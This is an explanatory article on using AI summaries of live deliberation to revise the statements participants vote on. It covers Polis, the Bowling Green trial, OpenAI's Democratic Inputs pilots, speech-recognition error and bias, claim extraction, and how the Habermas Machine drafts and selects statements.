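# Using AI summaries of live deliberation to update the statements participants vote on

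## What it means to update a statement from a live discussion

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people exchange reasons before they reach or report a judgement, as in citizens' assemblies and many online consultations. To get a usable result, organisers often ask participants to vote agree, disagree or pass on short written statements. Organisers usually write some of these statements before the discussion starts, and the wording stays the same however much the discussion develops. Since 2023, researchers have explored having a language model (an AI system that produces text in response to text) summarise the discussion while it is still going on and use the summary to revise the statements or write new ones. The same people would then vote on the new wording.

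The attraction of using AI summaries is mostly scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an old trade-off in which the depth of exchange typically declines as the number of participants grows. Someone chairing a meeting of twelve can keep everyone's reasons in mind and reword a proposal on the spot, but nobody can do that for two thousand people.

### Voting on statements in Polis

Much of the work in this area starts from Polis, an open-source platform that dates from 2012 and is maintained by a non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project. An organiser posts an open question. Participants answer with short statements and vote on other people's, but they cannot reply to a statement.

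*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Polis that groups participants using only their votes, not the words in the statements. The software puts the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where agree can be coded as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Principal components analysis finds the two directions along which the rows differ most. This gives every participant a position on a flat map, where people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. It places a few centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group.

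Once the groups are formed, Polis identifies the statements that best separate one group from the rest and those that the groups share. It scores the shared statements by group-informed consensus, which is high only when a statement has support in every opinion group, so a large overall majority is not enough. In *Polis*, the platform's original description, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) credit it with discouraging trolling and directly affecting legislation.

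Much depends on the statements in a Polis conversation, because on average around 90 per cent of participants only vote and never write anything. They can express a view only by reacting to somebody else's wording. A resident who would accept a ban on cars in the city centre as long as delivery vans could still get in cannot record that view until someone submits it as a statement. In a large conversation, with thousands of statements, most people also vote on fewer than a hundred, which can leave over 90 per cent of the table of votes empty.

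Organisers write seed statements before the discussion begins, to give the first arrivals something to vote on and to try to cover the likely positions. Small and colleagues worry that these statements can have an outsized influence on what follows. They also report, from years of running Polis, that subtle shifts in wording can greatly change how people react. Updating a statement therefore creates what is in effect a new question, which has to start with no votes whether it replaces the earlier statement or is added alongside it.

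### What a human facilitator does

The proposal draws on a human practice that predates the software. A facilitator, the person who runs the discussion, listens to one side, puts its position into words and asks whether that is right. The speakers often correct it, and the facilitator tries again. According to Small and colleagues, this continues until the exchange reaches a fixed point and each side feels understood. They connect the practice with Nonviolent Communication, an approach to conflict resolution that strongly influenced the design of Polis.

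Experienced Polis facilitators do something related. They watch a conversation, form a hunch about where people might agree, and add a statement that expresses it. Participants' votes, rather than their nods, then show whether the hunch was correct.

A facilitator reflects a position back to check that they understood it, and puts a statement to the vote to find out whether people agree with it. A shopkeeper can confirm that a sentence describes perfectly what the cyclists want and still vote disagree. People can also vote agree on a sentence that none of them would recognise as their own point. A high agree vote is therefore poor evidence that a summary was faithful, and if a model takes over the facilitator's writing, somebody still needs a separate way to ask participants whether the summary says what they meant.

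*Computing consensus* (2026), in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, is more hostile. It draws on media coverage of Polis and on its developers' public discussions to argue that the developers have redefined consensus, from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds in data. If consensus is such a pattern, a language model looks like the obvious tool for finding it. The criticism seems fair for a plain Polis conversation, where participants don't reply to each other. It is weaker when people argue aloud before they vote, provided the discussion changes the wording of the statements.

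### The 2023 proposal

Small and colleagues, a team from the Computational Democracy Project and the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a language model write new statements for participants to vote on during a live conversation. From statements with broad support across all participants, the model would write others that it predicts will have similar support. From statements that one opinion group favours, it would write others for that group. "Live" here means that voting is still open. Participants type their contributions, so they don't have to meet in person and no speech needs transcribing. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the subject of *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), later applied a related idea to participants' opinions and critiques.

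They expected common ground to surface faster and conversations to "converge" faster, meaning that one could sooner predict people's votes from the votes already in the table and see where each person stands on the opinion map. A conversation could converge in this sense even if it split into two camps that agree about nothing. Neither hypothesis covers whether participants would feel understood, which was the facilitator's reason for reflecting back what they said.

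The team ran a trial on a conversation that had already finished. In 2018, the Computational Democracy Project and a local newspaper had asked residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. About 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part, roughly ten or more times the usual rate for such an exercise. Although the town was deeply divided over national issues, participants found common ground on local matters such as traffic and internet access.

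Small and colleagues gave these statements, with their vote counts, to Anthropic's language model Claude in batches, because the version they used could take in only about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Claude summarised each batch, and they merged the summaries into one. They then used this summary in a second prompt asking for new consensus statements, and Claude wrote six. In one, it wrote that "our infrastructure and public amenities could use continued improvement and investment", and in another that "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community".

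The team found that the six statements had the typical tone and style of consensus statements from real conversations, but they seem too vague for anyone to vote against or for a mayor to act on. The vagueness probably came from the merged summary used to draft them, which listed "general agreement on issues around traffic" and several other topics but not what people had agreed should happen. The team later gave the whole conversation at once to a version of Claude with a 100,000-token window, which produced much better summaries. These included specific positions, for instance that one opinion group favoured treating addiction as a health issue while the other leaned towards harsher sentences for drug users.

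No resident of Bowling Green voted on Claude's wording, so both hypotheses went untested. The conversation had taken place five years earlier, and as Small and colleagues acknowledge, only live participants can show whether a statement is a point of consensus. Testing the wording with live participants would have required building the whole method into the Polis software, which the team left out of the study's scope.

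They also left five questions open:

- What share of the statements in a conversation may a language model write?
- Which measures and procedures should decide when, and how often, its statements go in?
- Should the platform show these statements to voters with the same probability as human ones?
- How should participants learn that a model wrote them?
- How can anyone measure the effect of the nudges that a model introduces?

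The number of statements a model adds to Polis can affect the results. Polis maps opinion using principal components analysis, which responds to correlated votes, so a cluster of similar statements about one issue pulls the whole map towards that issue. Ten variations on parking charges from a model might change the opinion groups even if no participant had changed their mind. Polis also shows participants a statement more often if it is new, has high agreement and attracts few passes. An agreeable platitude from a model would probably do well on all three.

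The model's own leanings could act as a nudge. When Small and colleagues had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements, its votes were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive of the two opinion groups. They tentatively suggest that human review of each model-written statement may be enough. They also want group-informed consensus to stay at the core of the system, so that minority opinion groups don't fall back under majority rule. For disclosure, they suggest a few options, including telling voters right after they have voted.

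### Three pilots with live participants

In the same year, OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, drew nearly 1,000 applications, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI did not intend the experiments to be binding on any decision, at least at that stage. Three of the teams worked on parts of the process of turning what people say into what people vote on next.

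Recursive Public was a project of the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recursive Public* that most deliberations take a single issue to a single group over a single period and produce a single output. They wanted the summary of one deliberation to inform the next. An international cohort of 528 people used Polis to set out their priorities for AI governance, and analysts and language models summarised the results. Contentious matters then went to a narrower "deep dive", in which a youth cohort of 327 and a Taiwanese cohort of 212 considered whether an AI system's answers on topics such as women's rights should change with the country or culture in which people use it.

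In the pilot's broad, agenda-setting stage, 307 of 389 statements reached at least 70 per cent agreement. In the deep dive, the youth cohort reached that level on 2 of 51. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on broad questions may break down when people face narrower decisions. If they are right, a model instructed to find consensus can easily succeed by making the wording broader, and the Bowling Green statements look like an example of this. But the Taiwanese cohort, working on the same narrow question, reached 70 per cent on 43 of 75 statements, so who voted and which statements they saw may have mattered as much as how narrow the question was.

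Only the Taiwanese strand followed its online vote with a live discussion, in which around 40 people met face to face to build on the online results. Afterwards, 36 more participants added opinions to the online discussion, and the organisers saw the key points narrow. This was the closest the pilot came to a full cycle, and people rather than software carried the material from one stage to the next. The team left "automated recursion", in which software would spot a new agenda item and immediately suggest questions for a follow-up deliberation, for future work. They also thought they would need a longer period to test properly how the outputs of one process feed into another.

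OpenAI's project list, in the copy that Ecosyste.ms hosts, describes Deliberation at Scale, later renamed Common Ground, as small-group deliberation in AI-facilitated video calls. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) records the programme's demo day, where the mostly Dutch team presented its first version, a web app that matched people after they signed in. The team wanted the process to be open-ended, conversational and iterative.

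The third and last test had 449 participants. In a post that appears in Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?*, team member CeesJan Mol reported that participants responded 6,835 times to 602 statements, most of which they had made themselves, and that the team was confident people agreed on 226. That is about eleven responses per statement, which is little evidence for judging whether support extends across opinion groups. People left some calls in the middle, and one participant could not tell whether anyone saw their answers because nobody responded. The test suggests that strangers in small video calls can generate many statements and vote on them in quantity. Mol's figures include no comparison with unaided groups, so how much the AI facilitation contributed is unknown.

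The Philippine news organisation Rappler went furthest towards letting a model do the writing. In September 2023 it launched aiDialogue, a chat room run by Rai, which was ChatGPT instructed to act as a focus group moderator (Rappler, 2023). Rai synthesised what users typed, asked follow-up questions and then proposed policy ideas. Rappler also ran focus groups with human moderators, partly for people who were less comfortable with the technology. It reported that 15 consultations had produced 95 initial policy ideas by 19 October. It kept the groups small so that each idea would be easier to trace back to what participants had contributed.

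The design was meant to combine the depth of a focus group with the scale of a survey, with people judging the policy ideas. Rappler's published summary gives the number of ideas but no votes on them. It also reports that more participants found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and that those sessions made people feel heard. That is awkward for a method modeled on a facilitator who makes people feel understood. The ideas were often too vague to enforce, and Rappler (2024) concluded that human experts had to add detail. Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler's head of data and innovation, says in DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* that since the pilot, local governments have used the tool to consult their constituents and have then drawn up local policies.

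OpenAI reported that many of the programme's ten teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. This makes it harder to judge new wording by its votes. If a revised statement does better on Tuesday than the original did on Monday, the wording may not be the reason.

### The procedure step by step

In an update round, people talk, a model summarises the discussion and drafts new wording from it, and the same people vote on that wording. None of the three pilots ran a full round. The invented example below combines the parts described above to show how one could go. A city council brings forty residents together to discuss cars in the city centre.

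1. The organisers set the question and write seed statements. The council asks what should change about cars in the centre and offers twelve seed statements. One of them reads: "The city should ban private cars from the centre." The organisers also explain that they will record the discussion and that a language model will help to write new statements.

2. The residents take a first vote. On the ban, 22 agree, 14 disagree and 4 pass. Their votes on all twelve statements sort them into two opinion groups, one of 24 people and one of 16. In the larger group 20 people agree with the ban, and in the smaller group only 2 do. The ban has a majority but very little group-informed consensus.

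3. The residents talk, and software records them and extracts their points. A shopkeeper says that her suppliers must be able to reach her door. A man drives his father, who cannot walk far, to a clinic in the centre. A nurse starts work in the afternoon and finishes after the last bus has gone. A cyclist thinks that every exemption will become a loophole. The model lists these points and attaches a source link to each, a recorded connection to the passage of transcript it rests on.

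4. The model summarises the discussion and writes draft statements, wording that nobody has yet put to the vote. The organisers choose this one from several: "The city should keep private cars out of the centre from 10 am to 6 pm, except for deliveries and disabled passengers."

5. The facilitator checks the draft against what people said. The two exemptions lead back to the shopkeeper and to the man with the elderly father, who both confirm them. The hours lead back to nobody, since the model made them up, and the facilitator strikes them out. The draft also has poor coverage, meaning that it fails to represent some of the individual contributions. The nurse is missing from it, and so is the cyclist. Her point becomes a second draft, "The city should run buses past midnight before it restricts cars", and his becomes a third, "Any ban on cars should apply without exemptions."

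6. The residents vote on the new wording. The organisers leave the original ban in place beside the three revised statements, so that people can compare them, and every new statement starts with no votes. The ban with exemptions wins 19 of the 24 people in the larger group and 10 of the 16 in the smaller one.

7. The facilitator takes the result back into the discussion. The residents see how each opinion group voted and turn to what still divides them, which is mainly the buses. The organisers then either begin another update round or stop.

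8. The organisers find out whether the summary changed anyone's views. Support in the smaller group went from 2 people for the original ban to 10 for the version with exemptions, but these are different proposals, and some of those 10 may have held the same opinion all along without a statement that fitted it. So the organisers ask each resident privately, before the first vote and again after the last, how freely cars should be able to enter the centre, and at some of the tables they let the discussion run without any summary at all.

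## Recording the discussion and extracting the points people made

In the council example, software had to turn the residents' discussion into a list of points before the model could draft anything. The software first transcribes the speech and labels each passage with the speaker's name, then separates the text into individual claims. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later, because a facilitator who checks a draft statement against a faulty transcript will find that they match.

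### Who said what

Speech recognition software transcribes the words, but working out who spoke them is a separate task called diarisation. Diarisation software cuts the recording into short stretches, describes the voice in each as a list of numbers, and groups the stretches that sound alike. This produces labels such as "speaker 1", which somebody still has to match to people, for instance by using the introductions at the start. This is harder with a single microphone in the middle of a table, because similar voices can end up under one label and people who talk at once produce one mixed signal. Giving each person their own microphone or device helps a lot, because the channel then identifies the speaker.

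The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform controls who can speak. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes its video rooms, which hold about 8 to 15 people and have no human moderator. Microphones stay muted until someone clicks a button to speak. That person gets 45 seconds, and anyone else who clicks joins a queue that the whole room can see. Participants can bypass the queue only with a 15-second interruption, which pauses the speaker's clock. Each turn has logged start and end times, and typically its own recording and transcript, so the software's log identifies each speaker. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025, and 54 of its deliberations had at least 100 participants.

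The queue probably makes conversation stiffer. A reply can arrive three or four speakers after the remark it answers, so the transcript identifies each speaker clearly but exchanges are scattered through it. Still, the queue doesn't seem to stop people from changing their minds. Gelauff and colleagues point to a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to a face-to-face group with a moderator, a video call with a moderator, or the platform, and found similar shifts of opinion in all three. Organisers can switch the queue off, but this brings back overlapping speech.

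The platform already uses live transcripts to flag abusive remarks to human supervisors and to track which of the prepared arguments a group has neglected. It deliberately doesn't summarise, because its designers built it for Deliberative Polling, a method that surveys people before and after small-group discussion and whose moderators avoid rephrasing what participants say. Its use so far therefore supports the recording step but provides little evidence about the rest of an update round.

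*ARGUSCALE* (Keelawat, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with open conversation instead. It is built for instructors who have to follow several student discussions at once. Students talk freely in the breakout rooms of a video call while a web page captures their audio and a commercial service transcribes it live. A language model then marks new opinions, disagreements and attempts to steer the discussion, while other software checks for hesitation, uncertainty and interruptions. In two online classes, each with 12 students who talked in four groups for ten minutes, the system marked 283 such moments, including 104 opinions, 21 disagreements and 14 interruptions.

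Those deployments show that software can process several free conversations live. However, they are an easy test of handling crosstalk, because three students on a video call probably talk over each other far less than eight residents round a table would. Keelawat and colleagues also measured accuracy only for hesitation and uncertainty, and relied on earlier research for the marks that depend on what people said.

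The Stanford platform handles multilingual events by giving each room a single language, which keeps transcription simple. A 2022 event on bullying in virtual worlds worked this way, with 7,863 participants from 32 countries and 19 languages. Combining the points from all the rooms still requires translation, and a room where people switch between languages would need software that can follow the switches.

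### Errors in the transcript

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. One counts the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words that people actually spoke (N):

(S + D + I) / N

The error rate counts all words equally, but some matter more than others to a speaker's position. Suppose the shopkeeper says, "I run a shop on the square and I do not want the council to ban cars from the centre." That is 20 words. If the software drops "not", the error rate is 5 per cent, but the transcript reverses her position. If it drops "a" and "and" and writes "squares" for "square", the rate is 15 per cent, but her position is unchanged. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that any particular sentence is right, and passages with a negation, a number or a condition are worth listening to again.

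Error rates also depend heavily on who is talking and how. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites a system that had an error rate of 2.4 per cent on a standard test of read speech and 34.3 per cent across twelve groups of speakers in another collection. An organiser who picks software by its advertised score could therefore get far more errors than expected.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on four groups of native English speakers from the north-western United States. The average error rate was 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African American speakers, 21 per cent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 per cent for ChicanX speakers, Americans of Mexican descent. Everyone read words from a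 list inside the same short phrase, so vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the gaps. Pronunciation is the more likely cause. For example, "pen" sounds like "pin" in some accents, and the software writes "pin".

The study had only four speakers in each group and tested the systems as they stood in 2022, so its exact figures won't apply to a current product, but other research finds gaps in the same direction. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews work on four American dialects in which recognition was worst for women who spoke the minority dialects. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) also reports worse recognition for children and older adults, and *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites higher error rates in German clinical recordings for speakers born outside Germany. Organisers can check for gaps in their own recordings by correcting ten minutes of each table's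 transcript by hand and comparing error rates between speakers. If the software garbles one resident's sentences three times as often as another's, the model has less of what she said to summarise.

Speech recognisers also sometimes produce fluent text that nobody spoke. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading systems on recordings of companies' earnings calls and had people mark any text with no counterpart in the sound. The systems produced such text in an average of 31 per cent of 3,611 difficult clips, with a range from 21 to 44 per cent. The team had picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so we should not expect these rates in an ordinary meeting. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports a lower rate for more orderly speech, with 142 invented outputs among 1,950 hand-checked examples from the European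 Parliament, or about 7 per cent.

Most of the invented text in the earnings calls was short and repetitive. Each system's ten most common phrases made up 55 per cent of its invented text on average, and often included "thank you", "okay", "good", "yeah" and "yes". These are mostly harmless on an earnings call, but in a deliberation an invented "yes" after someone's proposal looks like support for it. Even for the systems that mainly added fillers, a language model graded more than a quarter of the inventions as severely distorting the meaning.

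Automatic checks do not yet solve this. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on one widely used system missed about four in ten of the affected clips, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Their annotators also set aside clips with several people speaking at once, so the problem could be worse in discussions where people talk over each other.

Running the recording through better software after the meeting can improve the archive, and the Stanford platform has done this since 2025. But it comes too late for statements that people voted on during the meeting, because a model that summarises live has to work from the live transcript, including any errors.

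### From transcript to separate claims

A transcript mixes claims with greetings, jokes, half-sentences and repetition. Software such as Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, can separate the claims from the rest. Devine and colleagues used it on written Polis statements in the Recursive Public pilot. Their version has four steps, which would run as follows on the council's transcript.

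1. A language model extracts the claims. The nurse says: "I finish after the last bus, so I drive, and I'd honestly rather not." The model writes this as two claims, that the last bus leaves before late shifts end and that some people drive only because they have no bus. It should attach her words to both as a source link.

2. Another model turns each claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Claims with similar meanings get nearby positions, even if they share few words.

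3. Clustering software groups the claims. A method called UMAP first flattens the map to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. HDBSCAN looks for dense patches and can leave isolated claims out of any group, while spectral clustering cuts the map where the connections between neighbours are weakest.

4. A language model writes a label and a short summary for each cluster, such as "Late buses".

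The same point usually comes up several times, so the claims also need merging. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), which documents a later version of the tool, lists the setting for how aggressively to merge duplicates as one of those organisers find most useful. "Run later buses, then ban cars" and "Run later buses instead of banning cars" share a topic and most of their words, so an aggressive merge would combine two opposed positions into one claim. A merged claim should also keep the source links of everyone who made it, so that three people who said the same thing are not recorded as one.

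The institute tested the tool on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Reviewers flagged about 26 of the 529 extracted claims (4.91 per cent) as inaccurate, misfiled or fit for removal. Across the tool's reports, up to 10 per cent of the extracted opinions were redundant or under the wrong topic. The model also used the word "convict", which the community avoids. These results come from GPT-4, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. The test did not measure coverage, because it counted errors only in the claims the model extracted and did not count the claims it missed.

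Tools also differ in how they identify topics. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025) reports that plain clustering consistently missed the distinctions that matter within a particular debate, and that results improved when a language model wrote topic descriptions for the software to cluster. For city council meetings, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) has a model list five to ten topics in each chunk of transcript, then merges the lists into ten fixed topics. Broad topics such as public safety suit a comparison between cities, but they would be useless for the forty residents, whose entire discussion might fall under transport.

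In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) tie every topic to a word-for-word quotation and don't limit topics to a fixed list. They processed 4,322 written submissions to a European Commission consultation and attached 20,951 quotations to 15,368 topic labels. The model found concerns outside the predefined categories, including age verification and digital ownership. A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, which it can't do for a paraphrase. With speech, however, the source is a transcript. If the transcript drops the "not" from the shopkeeper's sentence, the quotation would still pass the search, so her source link should lead to the recording as well.

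People also have to open the links. Keelawat and colleagues gave an early version of their tool to three teaching assistants, who had about as little time while monitoring discussions as a facilitator has in the middle of a meeting. None of them played any audio clips during the discussions, because the clips were too short to understand without what came before. After the team placed each marked moment on a timeline with its transcript, users skimmed the text first and listened to the few passages that seemed to need it.

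In *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) describe how they extended BCause, an online discussion tool, in ORBIS, a European research project. A trained model finds the issues, positions and arguments in a meeting transcript. A human curator corrects the structure and confirms where each piece belongs in the continuing online discussion. Other software then groups similar arguments, and a language model turns the groups into policy recommendations with links back to the transcript. The design is close to what an update round needs, but De Liddo and colleagues give no figures for how often the curators had to correct the model.

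Asking a model to extract agreement is riskier than asking it to extract single claims. Singh (2026) tested small open models in a bachelor's thesis, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*. While tuning the instructions on British parliamentary debates, Singh found that the model often reported points of consensus without several speakers having endorsed them. Larger models may well do better, but they won't resolve disagreement among people about what to extract. The two people who labelled the debates by hand overlapped only about halfway on what counted as a value, a tension or a point of consensus (an F1 score of roughly 0.5). It seems safer to extract who said what and use the vote to find out where participants agree.

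### Clusters of ideas and clusters of people

Talk to the City and Polis are easy to confuse because both produce coloured maps of clustered dots. Polis groups people by how they voted, while Talk to the City groups claims by what they mean. A "Late buses" cluster in Talk to the City could contain both "Run buses past midnight" and "The city can't afford night buses", whose supporters might belong to different opinion groups. Someone drafting a statement needs the clusters of claims to know what it should be about. They also need the opinion groups, which a transcript doesn't provide, to know whose support the statement lacks.

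Devine and colleagues preferred to map ideas when they set their agenda, because people from different political camps often share broad priorities. Before clustering, they cut 389 statements to 250 by removing those with five votes or fewer and those on which less than about three-quarters of voters gave the same answer. The map therefore left out much of the disagreement. That may be acceptable for finding shared priorities, but an organiser who wants to know where participants still disagree should cluster all the statements.

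Their clusters also depended on judgement. An analyst named them by hand, and Devine and colleagues accept that another analyst could legitimately have interpreted them differently. One cluster combined democratic control of AI with cybersecurity, but the two halves were far apart, and the researchers thought it was probably two clusters. BCause lets users choose from two to eight clusters and watch the themes split or merge. It seems sensible to try several numbers before drafting, since a concern that is hard to see within one of three broad clusters may have its own cluster when there are seven.

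### Unequal speaking time

Some people talk much more than others, and the summary has to account for that. Suppose the council seats its forty residents at five tables of eight, and each person raises one concern. At one table, the shopkeeper and the cyclist speak 60 per cent of the 6,000 words.

| Concern | Who raised it | Words | Share of words | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries must get through | Shopkeeper | 2,000 | 33% | 1 |
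| Exemptions become loopholes | Cyclist | 1,600 | 27% | 1 |
| Some people cannot walk far | Man with the elderly father, woman with a bad hip | 1,150 | 19% | 2 |
| The last bus leaves too early | Nurse, retired bus driver, student | 950 | 16% | 3 |
| Fumes outside the school | Parent | 300 | 5% | 1 |

If the summary has room for three concerns and ranks them by the number of words spent on each, it includes deliveries, loopholes and people who cannot walk far. It leaves out the buses, although more people raised them than any other concern. If it ranks concerns by the number of people who raised them, the buses come first and people who cannot walk far come second. Deliveries, loopholes and fumes, each raised by one person, tie for the remaining place.

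Counting people also has drawbacks. The shopkeeper may have used her 2,000 words to explain when lorries arrive and why she can't carry stock from the ring road. A workable exemption would depend on those details, which a count leaves out. Someone who mumbles "same for me" also counts as much as someone who has thought about the problem for years. And the parent's concern could be lost under either method. It would be better to draft from the complete list of claims, with the details and the number of people beside each, so the facilitator can see what a short summary would leave out.

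The instruction "summarise the discussion" does not specify which weighting to use. Because the model receives far more text from the shopkeeper than from the parent, it may well give the shopkeeper's views more weight. Counting by person requires matching each remark to the right speaker. If the software attributes the student's remark to the nurse, the count of people supporting later buses falls from three to two.

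A speaking queue reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. The Stanford platform caps each turn at 45 seconds, but a participant can take turn after turn if nobody else asks to speak. Its designers tried a queue that weighted turns to make participation slightly more equal, but preferred one that people could see and understand. They also added private nudges, which typically invite a participant to speak after three minutes of silence. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept the nudges from appearing on participants' screens, but the software still recorded them as shown. Researchers who rely only on the logs from that period would wrongly assume that participants saw the nudges.

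### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript doesn't record the views of a resident who says nothing. She may agree, object, feel bored or be waiting for a gap, and a summary of the talk can't distinguish between these. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied a 2021 event on the Stanford platform with 617 participants in 116 groups, and used a language model to code 6,232 spoken statements for the position they supported. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal tended to move towards it in the survey afterwards. The same was true, somewhat more weakly, of members who had not spoken on that topic. The study can't show that the talk caused the shift, but it suggests that quiet people's opinions change in ways that a summary of what was said can't pick up.

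People also often agree silently. Four people may nod while the nurse speaks, but the transcript will show only one person worried about buses. Muted microphones make it clear who said what on the Stanford platform, but they also shut out the murmured "mm, yes" that the software might have picked up as agreement.

The recording captures tone, but the transcript loses it. In text, "Fine, ban them, then" can be consent or exasperation. Keelawat and colleagues asked 20 instructors and teaching assistants to find the groups in which students were hesitant to speak. Using a searchable transcript and the audio, they found about half of those groups in nearly five minutes. Using ArguScale, which marks pauses, fillers and drawn-out speech, they found 96 per cent in under 20 seconds.

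The system also sometimes marked less fluent speakers of English as hesitant, because they paused and said "um" throughout. If the recogniser had already mistranscribed a resident's words because of her accent, a summary that described her as unsure would weaken her point further. These labels are better used to help a facilitator decide where to listen than to help a model infer what someone thinks.

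People can also react without speaking. DemocraticReflection, the second ORBIS tool that De Liddo and colleagues describe, gives an audience cards to tap on their phones while software transcribes the speakers and matches each tap to the moment it refers to. The team tried it at a panel of four experts with an audience of 25. When the panel reached a proposed European law on liability for AI, taps on "It will not work" rose sharply, which a transcript of the experts would not have shown. The software also flagged a tension between an expert's remarks on community-generated data and the audience's ethical concerns. It drafted a question about whether relying on such data was ethical, which the facilitator asked the panel.

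## Drafting a revised statement and choosing between drafts

By this stage the council has a list of claims and knows how many people made each one. A model then turns the list into statements that residents can vote on. It could write quite different statements from the same list, depending on its instructions, and if it writes several, someone has to choose which ones residents see.

### What to ask the model to write

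Organisers can have the model edit an existing statement or write a new one. Editing suits an objection to part of a proposal. For example, the model can keep the wording of the ban on private cars and add an exemption for deliveries and disabled passengers, so residents can compare the two versions directly. The nurse needs a new statement, because no change to the terms of the ban would give her a late bus. If the model added her point to the existing statement, nobody could tell whether a "disagree" vote referred to the ban, the exemptions or the bus.

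A new statement can stay close to what people said or go beyond it. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to draft joint statements for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and instructed it to preserve the participants' own words and phrases. They also suggest that a model could combine ideas into proposals that nobody had made, since a balanced package might win support that its parts would not get alone. For the council, such a package might be "The city should start night buses first and then ban private cars, except for deliveries." No resident proposed this, so source links can show only where the parts came from, and the vote has to show whether residents support the whole package.

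Most of these systems look for common ground, but they could be instructed to look for disagreement instead. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that one could prompt the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's drafting system, to bring out areas of dissent. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) count a sentence of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a kind of common ground. That works in a summary but is awkward to vote on, because someone who votes disagree could be disputing either half. A statement meant for voting is clearer if it takes a position on the disputed point. The cyclist's "Any ban on cars should apply without exemptions" will probably score badly on group-informed consensus, but votes on it will show the council who opposes the compromise.

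Organisers also have to choose how many statements to put forward. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine, which produces a single consensus statement, with Polis, which maps disagreement, and with methods that select a slate of statements to represent opinions proportionally. If the council wanted a slate of five for its opinion groups of 24 and 16, three statements would go to the larger group and two to the smaller. A slate can represent a minority even if none of its statements expresses common ground. But a slate takes participants longer to read and vote on, so even if a model can write fifty drafts in a minute, organisers still need a way to discard most of them.

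### How the Habermas Machine drafts and selects

The Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It imitates a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. The participants never talk to each other. As *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes it, a round on one question takes about 15 minutes and goes like this:

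1. Each member of a group of about five has five minutes to type an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Opinions can be 10 to 200 words long, and they averaged 65. Most people gave a position and a reason for it.

2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.

3. A second model, called a personalised reward model, reads one person's opinion and one candidate, and gives a score for how much that person is likely to agree. It does this for every person and every candidate, which produces a predicted ranking of the 16 candidates for each member of the group.

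4. The software holds a simulated election with those predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and the election to produce several winners, so that people have a choice.

5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves. A real election, under the same rule, picks the group's initial statement.

6. Each person privately types a critique of the initial statement. The model receives the critiques together with the original opinions and the statement, and goes through the drafting and the simulated election again.

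7. The participants rank the revised statements, and then say whether they prefer the winner to the initial statement.

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, an earlier Google DeepMind language model. The team trained the drafting model, which has 70 billion parameters, on opinions paired with group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters, and learned from the rankings that participants gave. The team broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores, a and b, into the probability that someone prefers the first statement to the second:

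1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the model gives one draft a score of 2 for the shopkeeper and another a score of 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that she prefers the first. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

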